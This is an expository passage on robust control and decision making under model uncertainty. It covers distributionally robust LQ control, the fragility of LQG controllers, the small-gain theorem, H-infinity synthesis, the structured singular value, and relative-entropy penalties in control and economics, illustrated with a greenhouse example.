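*Distributionally robust optimisation* chooses the decision with the smallest worst-case expected cost over an ambiguity set of distributions. It is now common when designers have to estimate a distribution from limited data. Martin and Belgioioso (2026) explain in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* that treating an estimate as the truth when optimising can amplify the estimate's errors, an effect they call the optimizer's curse.

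In the control version, the unknown distributions are those of the noise in a system that someone steers over many periods. The system evolves as

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ,  yₜ = Cxₜ + eₜ.

In a large greenhouse, xₜ could list the temperature deviations in several zones and uₜ the heating in each. The matrix A describes how deviations persist and spread, B describes the effect of the heating, and wₜ is outside disturbance, such as a gust of cold air. The sensor readings yₜ contain errors eₜ. The cost is the sum of xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ over the periods, plus a similar term for the final state, so it penalises both large deviations and heavy use of the heaters. The controller can use past and present readings, but not future ones.

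If the noise is normal with known variances, the solution has been standard since the 1960s. The Kalman filter computes the best estimate of the state from the readings so far, and the controller multiplies that estimate by a fixed matrix to get its action. The matrix doesn't depend on the noise. With perfect sensors and independent zero-mean noise, the best policy is therefore the same for every noise distribution, so a controller loses no performance by not knowing the distribution. With imperfect sensors, the problem is harder because the best estimate of the state depends on the noise and, for general distributions, is extremely hard to compute. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is so even for a single period with independent noise and uniformly distributed disturbances.

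Linear policies avoid this difficulty, because their expected cost depends on zero-mean noise only through its covariance matrix (the table of variances and covariances). To see why, collect the starting state and all the noise terms in one long vector ξ. If each action is a linear function of the readings, then every state and every action is a linear function of ξ. The total cost is quadratic in the states and actions, so it equals ξᵀMξ for some matrix M that depends on the policy but not on the noise distribution. Written out, this is a sum of terms Mᵢⱼξᵢξⱼ. Because the noise has mean zero, the average of ξᵢξⱼ is the covariance Σᵢⱼ, and so

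expected cost = Σᵢⱼ MᵢⱼΣᵢⱼ = trace(MΣ).

Martin and Belgioioso state this result in an equivalent form. In the correction example, which is the smallest case, ξ contains only the drift and the sensor error, and the formula gives (1 − k)² + k²v.

Against a linear policy, then, nature only needs to choose a covariance matrix. A nonlinear policy might do better if nature chose noise that is far from normal, because it could exploit the noise's shape. *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best policy is still linear in the readings and that the worst noise is normal. The proof assumes that nature picks a distribution for the starting state and for each noise term, within a fixed Wasserstein distance of a normal reference distribution. It also assumes that all the noise has mean zero and is independent, the number of periods is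 finite, and the designer knows A, B and C.

A minimax theorem does not apply directly because nature's set of distributions is not convex. Mixing two distributions with independent noise usually produces one with dependent noise. Taşkesen and colleagues instead use two simpler games to bound the answer from above and below. They first subtract from each reading the part caused by the controller's earlier actions, which removes the circular dependence between readings and actions.

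One simpler game restricts the designer to linear policies and lets nature use any distribution with an allowed covariance. This favours nature, so the designer's cost is at least as high as in the original game. In the other, nature moves first and may use only normal noise. This favours the designer, so her cost is at most as high as in the original, and her best reply to normal noise is linear. In both games, nature therefore chooses a covariance matrix and the designer chooses a linear policy, with the same cost formula. Only the order of play differs, and by Sion's theorem it doesn't affect the cost. The original game's cost lies between these two equal costs, so it is the same.

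For a single sensor, the Wasserstein distance between two zero-mean normal distributions is the difference between their standard deviations. Suppose the greenhouse designer takes the middling batch, with standard deviation 1, as her reference model and guards against every distribution within distance 1. The standard deviation can then be as high as 2, so the worst variance is 4, which again gives k = 0.2.

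The 2025 paper extends the theorem to many other ways of measuring distance, including relative entropy. The main conditions are that, among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, a normal one is closest to the reference model, and that the set of allowed means and second moments is convex and compact. The noise may now have a nonzero mean, and the best policy is a linear function of the readings plus a constant. Under a further mild condition, the worst-case noise has a mean of zero and the constant disappears. The designer could cancel a predictable offset, so extra variance does more harm than it would.

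Taşkesen and colleagues also show that the worst noise is at least as variable as the reference noise in every direction. They conclude, as a rule of thumb, that a designer who doubts her noise model can inflate its covariance and solve the ordinary problem. Their algorithm finds the exact worst case by repeatedly solving an ordinary problem and shifting the covariances towards those that raise the cost fastest. Under stronger assumptions, the results carry over to an infinite horizon with average cost, where the best policy and the worst noise distribution stay the same over time even though the distribution is allowed to vary.

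The 2023 argument partly depends on the reference model being normal. If it isn't, the upper half of the argument still works, so a linear policy keeps its guarantee, but the lower half fails and a nonlinear policy might do better. For Wasserstein distance, the 2025 paper extends the result to elliptical distributions, a family that includes the Laplace and logistic distributions. Martin and Belgioioso instead centre their set on recorded samples of the noise and restrict the designer to linear policies from the start.

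The theorems also exclude some ordinary faults. Even the 2025 version requires the product of any two different noise terms to average zero. A sensor that reads one degree too high all day breaks this condition, because its errors at noon and at one o'clock are both positive on average. The sensor mounted above the heater also breaks it, because its errors depend on what the controller does. Both papers also assume that A, B and C are known, so neither guarantee covers a greenhouse that loses heat faster than the designer thinks.

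## The control-engineering view: feedback that needs no error distribution

If a greenhouse loses heat faster than its designer thinks, the error is in the matrix A. Independent random noise describes this error poorly because the extra loss depends on the greenhouse's temperature, which depends on the heating, which depends on the readings. Since the late 1970s, control engineers have bounded the size of such errors without assigning them probabilities. They then look for a feedback loop that is stable for every error within the bound, meaning that a deviation dies away once its cause has stopped.

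### Optimal controllers with almost no margins

Engineers turned to this approach after some disappointments with *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) control, the standard method for normal noise, which combines a Kalman filter with a fixed matrix. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recount that in the mid-1970s an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made it surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A design study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also went badly, and its conclusion recommended common-sense changes to the theoretically optimal design. Safonov and Fan blame inadequate attention to stability margins in both cases.

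A *gain margin* is the range of factors by which the true effect of the control action can differ from the modelled effect without making the loop unstable. If the range is 0.5 to 3, the loop stays stable as long as the heaters are between half and three times as strong as the designer assumed. A *phase margin* is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, expressed as an angle, where 360 degrees is one full cycle of an oscillation. Lag is dangerous because a correction that arrives after the deviation has changed sign makes the deviation bigger.

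A controller that measures the whole state exactly and minimises a quadratic cost has generous stability margins. For continuous time and a single control input, Kashyap and Lessard (2023), in *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators*, give the classical result that the loop stays stable when its gain is multiplied by any factor above one half, or when its phase lags by any amount below 60 degrees. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed by counterexample that no such guarantee holds when a Kalman filter has to estimate the state.

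His system has two state variables, one control input and one noisy measurement, and deviations grow if nobody corrects them. Let m be the true strength of the control action divided by the assumed strength. The designer's choices come down to two numbers, d and f, both greater than 4. The first grows with the size of the disturbances she assumes, and the second with her penalty on deviations. The loop can be stable only if

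d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0 and 1 + (1 − m)df > 0.

The second condition requires m to be below 1 + 1/(df). Since df is always more than 16, a control action 6.25% stronger than assumed makes the loop unstable whatever she chooses. If she assumes larger disturbances or penalises deviations more heavily, the upper limit on m falls towards 1. If she does both, the lower limit rises towards 1 as well.

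*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) works out a discrete-time version with large values of both. The gain margin is 0.9802 to 1.0007 and the phase margin is 0.070 degrees, so the loop fails if the control action is 0.07% too strong or 2% too weak, or if it lags by about a five-thousandth of a cycle. The controller is optimal for the assumed model and noise, but no engineer could build a heater to that tolerance.

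Doyle's system is unstable to begin with, but Venkataraman and Seiler point out that poor margins can also occur in stable systems. In a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, they find that the LQG controller is guaranteed to tolerate gain changes of only about 0.9%.

These results show a limit of Taşkesen and colleagues' advice to inflate the noise covariance when in doubt. In Doyle's example, inflating the disturbance variance makes the controller *more* sensitive to an error in B, which their theorem assumes is known. Venkataraman and Seiler explain that noise enters the loop from outside, whereas a model error acts inside it. The disturbance caused by a model error depends on the controller's actions, so it can grow without limit.

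Where the designer adds the noise also matters. An early remedy called *loop transfer recovery* adds fictitious noise at the point where the control action enters the system. In *An Approach to the LQG/LTR Design Problem with Specifications*, Mahinzaeim and Mehran (2025) explain that this can fully restore the full-state margins only if the system lacks certain dynamics, such as first responding to a correction in the wrong direction. They trace this restriction to Bode's integral. Even where full recovery is possible, designers usually stop short of it because it would make the controller too sensitive to sensor noise.

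Venkataraman and Seiler also tested whether the fragility disappears when a controller is learned instead of derived from the formulas. They applied reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves a controller by trial and error, to Doyle's example. To save time, they calculated the average results exactly instead of simulating them. The best controller the algorithm found performed 8.3% worse than the optimum, and its phase margin was still only 0.331 degrees.

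They then varied the strength of the control action at random during training, by up to 40% either way. Larger variations increased both the margins and the cost. This is a practical fix, but it assumes a distribution for the model error and gives no guarantee for the controller it produces.

### Loop gain

A small example shows how one can get a guarantee without a distribution. Suppose the greenhouse contains fermenting compost, which ferments faster when it is warm, so that an uncorrected deviation grows by 20% between readings. The deviation then follows

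x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

where u is the heating or cooling and w is any outside disturbance. Suppose the sensor is perfect and the controller sets u = −Kx. The deviation is then multiplied by 1.2 − K at each step, before the next disturbance arrives.

The *energy* of a signal is the sum of its squared values over time, and its size is the square root of its energy. The *loop gain* is the largest possible ratio of the deviation's size, ‖x‖, to the disturbance's size, ‖w‖, when the deviation starts at zero. (Engineers also use this term for the strength of a loop before they close it.) A loop gain of 6 means that the deviation can be up to 6 times as large as the disturbance, with up to 36 times its energy.

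To find the loop gain, note that the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes:

‖x‖ ≤ |1.2 − K| ‖x‖ + ‖w‖, so ‖x‖ ≤ ‖w‖ / (1 − |1.2 − K|).

No smaller bound would work, because a long enough steady push brings the deviation from target arbitrarily close to this one. With K = 0.367, a steady push of one degree per step eventually holds the greenhouse 6 degrees off target.

That value of K uses the least heating and cooling of any value that stabilizes the loop. The table below compares its results with those of two stronger controllers. The last two columns are long-run averages when the disturbances happen to be random and independent, with variance 1.

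| K | Loop gain from w to x | Tolerated error in the coefficient 1.2 | Mean square deviation | Mean square heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.367 | 6 | less than 1/6 | 3.27 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 2 | less than 1/2 | 1.33 | 0.65 |
| 1.2 | 1 | less than 1 | 1.00 | 1.44 |

In a greenhouse with many zones, w and x are lists of signals, but the definition is the same. For a linear system with constant coefficients, the loop gain equals the greatest amplification of any sinusoidal disturbance, whatever its frequency and however it is spread across the zones. This greatest amplification is called the *H-infinity norm*, after the Hardy space of functions to which such systems belong.

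LQG control minimises another measure, the *H2 norm*, which adds up the squared amplification over all frequencies. A tall but narrow peak in amplification adds little to this total, so an LQG controller can leave one in place. A small model error that feeds energy back into the loop at that frequency is then enough to make the loop unstable.

### The small-gain theorem

The tolerated errors in the table are the reciprocals of the loop gains. To see why, suppose the true coefficient is 1.2 + δ. The extra term δx(t) acts like a disturbance that the loop inflicts on itself, so the total disturbance is δx plus whatever comes from outside, d. With K = 0.367,

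‖x‖ ≤ 6(|δ| ‖x‖ + ‖d‖).

If |δ| is below 1/6, one can collect the terms in ‖x‖ and divide:

‖x‖ ≤ 6‖d‖ / (1 − 6|δ|).

The deviation therefore stays bounded. For example, an error of 0.1 raises the loop gain from 6 to 15. At δ = 1/6, the deviation is multiplied by 1 at each step, so it never decays.

The *small-gain theorem* generalises this. Suppose a stable system with gain γ sends its output to a second stable system, which sends its output back as a disturbance. The combined loop is stable if the second system's gain is less than 1/γ. The proof is the argument above, except that dividing by 1 − 6|δ| requires ‖x‖ to be finite, so we first apply the inequality to the signals up to some time T, over which their energy is finite. The inequality still holds because later signals can't affect earlier ones, and it gives the same bound for every T.

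The proof uses only one fact about the second system, its gain. The error in the greenhouse model could change with the weather, depend on past temperatures or be nonlinear, and nobody has to specify how likely each possibility is. Safonov and Fan quote a 1966 remark by George Zames, one of the theorem's originators, that one may be able to assess a system's behaviour "from only coarse information" about it. They add that most control theorists regarded the theorem as an exotic plaything until the LQG failures gave them a use for it.

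The bound doesn't depend on the sign of the error, so it can be too cautious. With K = 0.367, a *constant* error δ makes the loop unstable only if it is at least 1/6 or at most −1.83. If the designer knows that she can only have underestimated how fast the greenhouse loses heat, δ is negative and the loop can tolerate a much larger error than the theorem guarantees. But if the error can take any linear form, the limit of 1/γ is exact, because some error of that size feeds the most amplified signal back with the worst possible timing.

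The theorem also explains the full-state margins. Kashyap and Lessard show that if something between the controller and the system multiplies the control signal by Δ, the optimal loop is stable as long as |1 − 1/Δ| < 1 at every frequency. If Δ is a constant factor k, the condition holds when k is above one half. If Δ is a pure lag of angle φ, the left side equals 2 sin(φ/2), so the condition holds for lags of less than 60 degrees.

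They note that guarantees are generally weaker in discrete time, and the compost example is consistent with this. The least-effort controller, which is optimal for a cost function that counts only the heating, tolerates factors from 0.545 to 6.

### H-infinity synthesis as a game

So far the designer has calculated the loop gain of a given controller. In *H-infinity synthesis*, she looks for a controller that makes this gain small. *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part I* (Zheng, Pai and Tang, 2023) compares this with LQG control. An LQG designer minimises the average cost under normally distributed noise, while an H-infinity designer minimises the largest cost that any disturbance with total energy of at most 1 can cause.

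The correction example shows what changes. Treat the drift x and the sensor error e as two numbers with no distribution, and let s be the designer's judgement of how large errors can be relative to the drift. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

((1 − k)x − ke)² ≤ ((1 − k)² + k²s²)(x² + e²/s²),

and the two sides are equal for some x and e. The best guarantee of this kind therefore minimises (1 − k)² + k²s², which is the old formula for expected loss with s² in place of the variance. If s = 2, the designer chooses k = 0.2, as she did under the minimax criterion. She has avoided probabilities, but she still has to judge the size of the errors, and k depends on that judgement just as it depended on v.

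Unlike the minimax guarantee, the new guarantee covers errors that depend on the drift. But it limits a ratio, so the loss can still be large. Suppose the error is always −2x, so that the sensor shows −x. With k = 0.2, the controller pushes the greenhouse the wrong way and the expected loss is 1.2² = 1.44. That is worse than the loss of 1 from doing nothing, but within the 1.6 that the guarantee allows here.

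With feedback over many periods, the designer fixes a number γ and looks for a controller that keeps the total cost at or below γ² times the energy of the disturbance. She can treat this as a game against an imaginary opponent who chooses the disturbance to maximize the total cost minus γ² times the disturbance's energy.

In the compost example, suppose that the cost in each period is x² + u² and that the opponent picks w after seeing u. Suppose also that, starting from a deviation x, the rest of the game is worth Px² to him. His best move is to push the deviation further in the direction it is already going. Working back one step gives

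P = 1 + 1.44/(1 + 1/P − 1/γ²) and K = 1.2/(1 + 1/P − 1/γ²).

The first of these is a *Riccati equation*, the type that also gives the matrices in LQG control. P must be below γ², or the opponent could keep gaining by making the disturbances larger. When γ is very large, the penalty on disturbances stops him from using them, and the solution is the ordinary optimum, K = 0.79. For γ = 2, K rises to 1.00. The lowest γ that any controller can achieve is 1.56, with K = 1.2, which removes the whole deviation at every step. So as the designer lowers γ to tighten the guarantee, K moves from the ordinary optimum towards full correction.

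This calculation assumes a perfect sensor. With noisy or partial measurements, the opponent can also corrupt the readings. Doyle, Glover and colleagues (1989) solved this problem for continuous-time linear systems in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*. For a given γ, their method uses one Riccati equation for control and another for estimation. A controller with a loop gain below γ exists if and only if both equations have positive definite solutions that give stable dynamics, and the largest eigenvalue of the product of the two solutions is less than γ². The eigenvalue condition is needed because control and estimation might each be feasible alone but not together.

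The designer then lowers γ until a condition fails. Doyle and colleagues also give a formula for all the controllers that achieve a given γ. Earlier methods needed several Riccati equations of increasing size and tended to produce very complicated controllers, whereas the main controller in the new formula (the "central" one) resembles an LQG controller and approaches it as γ grows. (The theory also has links with risk-sensitive control, which puts extra weight on large costs.)

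An H-infinity controller guards against the worst disturbance even if the actual disturbances are mild, and this criticism also motivates regret-optimal control. A small loop gain from outside disturbances to the cost doesn't by itself protect against every model error, so the designer also has to let the opponent act at the point where each model error enters the loop.

### Several model errors at once

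A real greenhouse has several model errors, each in a different place. Suppose there are two zones, and a fault in each zone's heater produces a disturbance. The loop responds with

z₁ = 4w₂ and z₂ = 0.25w₁,

where w₁ and w₂ are the disturbances from the two heaters and z₁ and z₂ are the signals that drive the faults. The largest amplification is 4, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for errors with a gain below 1/4.

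To reach this limit, an error would have to turn a quarter of z₁ into w₂. That can't happen if each heater's fault depends only on conditions in its own zone, because the errors are then w₁ = δ₁z₁ and w₂ = δ₂z₂. A signal that goes round the whole loop is multiplied by 4δ₂ × 0.25δ₁ = δ₁δ₂, so the loop is stable whenever δ₁ and δ₂ are both below 1 in size, which is four times the tolerance that the plain theorem gives.

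The example also shows why testing one heater at a time isn't enough. If δ₂ is zero, the loop is stable however large δ₁ is, and vice versa, but two errors of size 1 together can make it unstable. Safonov and Fan report that engineers in the 1970s still designed multi-loop systems one loop at a time, and that Doyle gave an example of this problem in 1979.

The *structured singular value*, μ, measures tolerance to errors with a known layout. Let M be the matrix that turns the disturbances w into the signals z at a given frequency. Kashyap and Lessard define

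μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest allowed Δ for which det(I − MΔ) = 0),

where Δ collects the errors, and the determinant is zero when a signal can sustain itself around the loop. The loop is stable for all errors with the allowed layout and a gain below the reciprocal of the largest μ at any frequency. If any matrix Δ is allowed, μ is the ordinary largest amplification, which is 4 in the example. If only diagonal Δ are allowed, μ is 1.

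Engineers often estimate μ by changing units. If they measure both of zone 1's signals in units four times as large, the responses in the example become z₁ = w₂ and z₂ = w₁, and the largest amplification falls from 4 to 1. This doesn't change the errors, because each is a ratio of two signals from the same zone. In any units, the largest amplification is an upper limit on μ, so a low value is always a valid guarantee. Safonov and Fan report that the best units give the exact value of μ when there are at most three complex-valued errors, and that finding those units is a convex problem, which computers can solve reliably.

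The same method can guarantee performance as well as stability. Suppose the designer wants the loop gain to stay below 3 despite heater faults. She adds a fictitious error that feeds the deviation back as an outside disturbance, with a gain of up to 1/3. If the loop is stable for every combination of such an error and an allowed fault, its gain is below 3 for every allowed fault. Safonov and Fan credit this idea to a 1982 paper by Doyle, Wall and Stein.

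Kashyap and Lessard use μ to study systems in which separate controllers each measure only part of the state. The optimal controllers keep the classical margins of one half and 60 degrees at every input, as long as each input acts directly only on its own part of the system and the cost has no terms that combine different inputs. In a two-part example where the first controller's input also acts directly on the second part, the gain margin shrinks severely.

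### Detectors and an autopilot

Pure LQG control recently proved too fragile at the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO). Each LIGO detector uses more than 300 controllers to stay in its operating state. The controllers steady suspended mirrors but also pass on sensor noise, which can hide gravitational waves. MacMillan and McCuller (2026), in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, redesigned one controller that keeps the mirrors aligned, to reduce both the total angular motion and the loss of *range*, the distance at which the detector can pick up merging neutron stars.

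They first computed LQG controllers with different weights on the two aims. On paper, some of these did better than LIGO's hand-tuned controller on both aims, but their phase margins were below 10 degrees. Engineers usually require at least 30. At some frequencies, the loop amplified sensor noise to about 70 times its level for slow signals. The detector's optical and mechanical properties drift, so margins this small would be unacceptable.

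Next, they searched for the controller with the least noise among those that keep this amplification below a limit γ. The limit also guarantees a phase margin. Let G be the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a signal. The loop amplifies sensor noise by |G/(1 − G)| and is on the edge of instability if G = 1. At a frequency where |G| = 1, the phase margin is the angle φ between G and 1. The distance |1 − G| is at most φ in radians, so the amplification is at least 1/φ. If the amplification can't exceed γ, φ must be at least 1/γ, which is 45 degrees for γ = 1.27.

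MacMillan and McCuller lowered γ until their solver could no longer find reliable solutions, and reached phase margins of about 45 degrees. The noise rose as the margins grew. Even so, they calculate that at the hand-tuned controller's phase margin, the new designs could reduce the lost range by a factor of ten, or the total motion by up to a factor of four. These figures come from a computer model fitted to measurements at LIGO's Hanford site, and the model could be wrong. If it is, the margins protect the loop's stability but don't guarantee the predicted noise.

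In this design, the designers minimise the average noise subject to a constraint on the H-infinity norm. MacMillan and McCuller explain that a controller with the lowest possible γ leaves no freedom to reduce the noise, and that the H-infinity norm of the original noise problem has no direct connection to the range. Minimising the average noise still requires a noise model, but the stability guarantee doesn't depend on that model.

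Engineers had applied H-infinity synthesis to flight control by 1989, when Kaminer, Khargonekar and Robel presented a lateral autopilot, which steers an aircraft from side to side, at the American Control Conference. They chose one nominal flight condition and converted the performance and robustness requirements into a standard H-infinity problem. They call this conversion the most interesting and difficult step.

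Mahinzaeim and Mehran judge that H-infinity methods have had only moderate success in engineering practice despite, and probably because of, their mathematical elegance. They cite the heavy computation and the need to formulate the optimisation problem first. The formulas give the best controller for a stated set of errors, but an engineer has to decide how wrong the model could be, at which frequencies and in which parts of the system.

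## The penalty view: a reference model that is only partly trusted

An ambiguity set either includes a model or excludes it. A designer who guards against every variance up to 4 takes a variance of 3.9 as seriously as a variance of 1, and doesn't consider a variance of 4.1 at all. Often, though, she has one model that she thinks is roughly right, and the further an alternative is from it, the less she believes it.

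The penalty view keeps that model as the *reference model* and lets an imaginary opponent distort it. The opponent may pick any distribution but incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the distortion. The approach began in control theory and spread to economics. In *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, Hansen and Sargent (2001) construct model economies whose private agents and policy makers all know that their models are approximations.

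### What a distortion costs

The usual charge is proportional to *relative entropy*. For a reference density q and an alternative p, this is

R(p‖q) = the average of log(p/q), taken under p.

The ratio p/q is how many times more probable a reading is under p than under q, so its logarithm measures the evidence that one reading gives for p over q. Relative entropy is the average evidence per reading when p is true. The penalty for a distortion is therefore small if the designer would need a lot of data to notice it.

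For normal distributions there is a closed formula, which Fochesato, Falconi and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust LQG with Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity Sets*, use to robustify LQG control. If both distributions have mean zero, the reference variance is 1 and the alternative variance is v, it reduces to

R = ½(v − 1 − log v).

This is 0.15 for v = 2 and 0.81 for v = 4. Relative entropy isn't a true distance, because swapping the two distributions changes it. With a reference variance of 4 and an alternative of 1, it is 0.32 instead of 0.81. It is infinite if p gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under q, so the opponent never chooses such a p.

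### Exponential tilting

Let L be the loss and θ the *penalty weight*, the price of one unit of relative entropy. The opponent picks p to maximise

E_p[L] − θR(p‖q),

where E_p means the average under p. To solve this, define a new density p* by multiplying q by e^(L/θ) at every outcome and dividing by Z = E_q[e^(L/θ)], so that it integrates to 1. Then

log(p/q) = log(p/p*) + L/θ − log Z.

Averaging under p and rearranging gives

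E_p[L] − θR(p‖q) = θ log Z − θR(p‖p*).

Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The opponent therefore does best by choosing p*, which gives him

θ log E_q[e^(L/θ)].

This reweighting is called *exponential tilting*. If θ = 1 and one outcome's loss is one unit higher than another's, tilting multiplies its probability relative to the other by e, about 2.7. When θ is large, the tilted distribution stays close to the reference model.

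The final formula contains only the reference model, and engineers had reached it by another route. *Risk-sensitive control* minimises exactly this quantity in place of the expected loss, because the exponential gives large losses extra weight. When θ is large, it is approximately

E_q[L] + Var_q[L]/(2θ),

so the designer accepts a higher average loss in return for a less variable one. Someone who fully trusts her model but dislikes variable losses chooses the same rule as someone who distrusts the model.

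David Jacobson solved the linear problem whose objective is the exponential of a quadratic cost in 1973 and related it to a game against a deterministic opponent. Peter Whittle extended the theory in 1981 to systems that the controller observes imperfectly. Ian Petersen, Matthew James and Paul Dupuis formulated the version with bounds on relative entropy in 2000. Hansen and Sargent describe this work as a response to the oversimplified assumption that shocks are independent and normal with mean zero. In problems with many periods, one must also specify whether the opponent may revise his distortion as readings arrive, which affects whether the designer will want to stick to her plan.

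### The correction example with a penalty

Suppose the greenhouse designer takes the middling batch as her reference model, with normal errors of variance 1. She trusts her model of the drift, so the opponent may distort only the error distribution, with a penalty of θ = 4/9 per unit of relative entropy.

Averaged over the drift, an error e causes a loss of (1 − k)² + k²e². Tilting multiplies the normal density, which is proportional to e^(−e²/2), by a factor proportional to e^(k²e²/θ). (In these two expressions, the base e is the usual constant.) The result is again a normal density with mean zero, and its variance is

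v* = 1/(1 − 2k²/θ).

The more strongly the controller acts on its readings, the worse the sensor the opponent chooses, despite the penalty. The designer's best reply to v* is k = 1/(1 + v*). Both equations hold when k = 1/3 and v* = 2. The table compares this solution with those for other penalty weights.

| Penalty weight θ | k | Worst-case variance | Loss, v = 0.25 | Loss, v = 1 | Loss, v = 4 |
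|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (full trust) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.500 | 1.250 |
| 0.96 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.400 | 0.520 | 1.000 |
| 4/9 | 0.333 | 2 | 0.472 | 0.556 | 0.889 |
| 0.107 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.650 | 0.680 | 0.800 |

At θ = 4/9, she gives up 0.056 if the reference model is right and saves 0.361 if the sensor is poor. The last row reproduces the minimax rule, under which she gives up 0.18 when the reference model is right.

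She also gets a guarantee without a hard edge. For k = 1/3, the opponent's maximum is 0.598, so under any error distribution p that is independent of the drift,

expected loss ≤ 0.598 + (4/9)R(p‖q).

The bound loosens gradually as the truth moves away from the reference model. A designer who instead fixed the radius, guarding equally against every distribution within a relative entropy of 0.153, would also choose k = 1/3, because the largest variance in that set is 2. But the two formulations are not interchangeable because, as Fochesato and colleagues point out, a fixed penalty does not ensure that the worst-case distribution lies inside the set the designer intended. At k = 0.4, for instance, an opponent penalized 4/9 per unit of relative entropy would choose a variance of 3.57. Either way, the designer has to find a sensible value for the penalty weight or the radius.

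### When the penalty is too small

The formula for v* holds only when 2k² is less than θ. Raising the variance by one unit adds k² to the expected loss and, when the variance is large, about θ/2 to the penalty. If k² is at least θ/2, the opponent always gains by raising the variance further, so the penalised loss is infinite. With θ = 4/9, this happens for every k above 0.47, including k = 0.5, the best choice under the reference model.

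Here the designer can always escape by acting less on the readings. She can't if the opponent may distort the drift as well, since doing nothing leaves her exposed to it. Suppose that he may choose any joint distribution of drift and error, starting from independent normal distributions with variance 1. The penalised loss is then

−(θ/2) log(1 − 2[(1 − k)² + k²]/θ).

The expression in square brackets has a minimum of 0.5, at k = 0.5. If θ is 1 or less, the penalised loss is therefore infinite for every k, and the criterion cannot be used to distinguish good rules from bad ones. The value θ = 1 is the *breakdown point*.

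Breakdown also connects the penalty view with H-infinity control. The penalty for shifting the mean of a standard normal disturbance by w is θw²/2, while the corresponding penalty in the H-infinity game is γ²w². The two games lead to the same controller when θ = 2γ². In the compost example, no controller can achieve a γ below 1.56, so with normal disturbances of variance 1 the breakdown point is 4.88. A designer who keeps lowering θ to be safer ends up with the H-infinity controller that has the lowest possible γ, and lowering θ below the breakdown point leaves the problem without a solution.

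### Forecasts that robustness leaves alone

When the opponent could distort both drift and error, the best k was 0.5 for every θ above 1, the same as if the designer trusted her model completely. Hansen and Sargent give a forecasting example with the same feature. A forecaster must predict a quantity that, given the data, is normal with mean m and standard deviation s. The loss is half the squared error, and the opponent may distort the quantity's distribution.

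If the forecast misses m by d, the penalised loss is

½θd²/(θ − s²) − ½θ log(1 − s²/θ),

provided θ exceeds s². Otherwise it is infinite. The first term is zero when d = 0, so the forecaster reports m whatever θ is. Suppose tomorrow's temperature has mean 15 and standard deviation 2, and θ = 8. The forecast is 15 degrees, as it would be without any distrust, but the forecaster now rates the expected loss at 2.77 instead of 2.

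Distrust has no effect on the forecast because of symmetry. If the forecast is too low, the opponent shifts the distribution upwards, which increases the loss from the mistake. If it is exactly m, neither direction is better for him, and he can only spread the distribution out. Hansen and Sargent warn that this result relies heavily on the normal reference model. It also relies on having a single reference model. If several models give different values of m, the forecaster has to decide how to weigh them.

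*You've Got to Be Efficient* (Adusumilli, 2026) extends the pattern in statistics. In its example, someone must decide whether to approve a drug for the whole United States after a trial held only in Pennsylvania. She has no prior for the drug's effect, and she also fears that the effect in Pennsylvania differs from the national one. No amount of data from Pennsylvania can show whether it does. Adusumilli allows every prior, and every likelihood whose average relative entropy from the assumed one is within a fixed bound.

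In large samples, the best estimate and the best rule for approving the drug are the same as if the likelihood were right, however large the bound. This again follows from the symmetry of the loss and of the set of distortions. Applied researchers sometimes use less efficient estimators because they consider the model wrong anyway, but Adusumilli concludes that misspecification alone can't justify this. The conclusion applies to distortions measured by relative entropy. Huber's contaminated errors, which can lie any distance away without added penalty, did change the best estimator.

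### Preferences with a price on distortion

Decision theorists usually work with utility, so their opponent minimises expected utility plus the charge. A chooser with *multiplier preferences* values each option at

min over p of {E_p[u] + θR(p‖q)}.

In 2006, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini gave axioms for a wider class, *variational preferences*, in which any suitable convex penalty c(p) can replace the relative entropy term. If c is zero for distributions in some set and infinite elsewhere, the chooser follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule. If c is zero only at q and infinite elsewhere, she maximises expected utility under q. If two choosers have the same utility function, the one with the lower penalty is more averse to uncertainty. As Hansen and Sargent note, the axioms don't determine the form of c, so relative entropy is an extra choice, made largely for tractability.

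The main change from Gilboa and Schmeidler is to the certainty independence axiom. Suppose a bet pays $100 with a reference probability of one half, utility equals money, and θ = 100. Its multiplier value is

−100 log(½ + ½e⁻¹) = $38.

The same bet with a prize of $1 is worth 49.9 cents. The chooser would therefore take a sure $45 over the large bet, but the small bet over a sure 45 cents. Certainty independence rules out this reversal, because scaling both options down by a factor of 100 is the same as mixing them with a constant of zero. Variational preferences satisfy only *weak certainty independence*, under which replacing one constant with another doesn't change the ranking if the proportions of the mixture stay fixed.

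This seems reasonable to give up. Penalizing distortions makes distrust matter more when more is at stake, whereas under the worst-case rule a bet has the same value per dollar at any size. But the penalty also gives θ the units of the loss. If the greenhouse designer doubled all losses by changing their scale and forgot to double θ, she would get a more cautious controller even though she trusted the model no less.

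### Separating misspecification from ambiguity

Multiplier preferences start from a single reference model, but the designer with the unlabelled sensor has three. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues extend the criterion to this case. They call the models that the decision maker has substantive reasons to consider *structured*. All other distributions are *unstructured* and serve only as a "protective belt" against errors in the structured ones. The opponent may choose any distribution p, and he pays according to its distance from the nearest structured model:

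min over p of {E_p[u] + min over structured q of c(p, q)}.

If the cost is θ times relative entropy, one can compute the multiplier value for each structured model separately and take the lowest.

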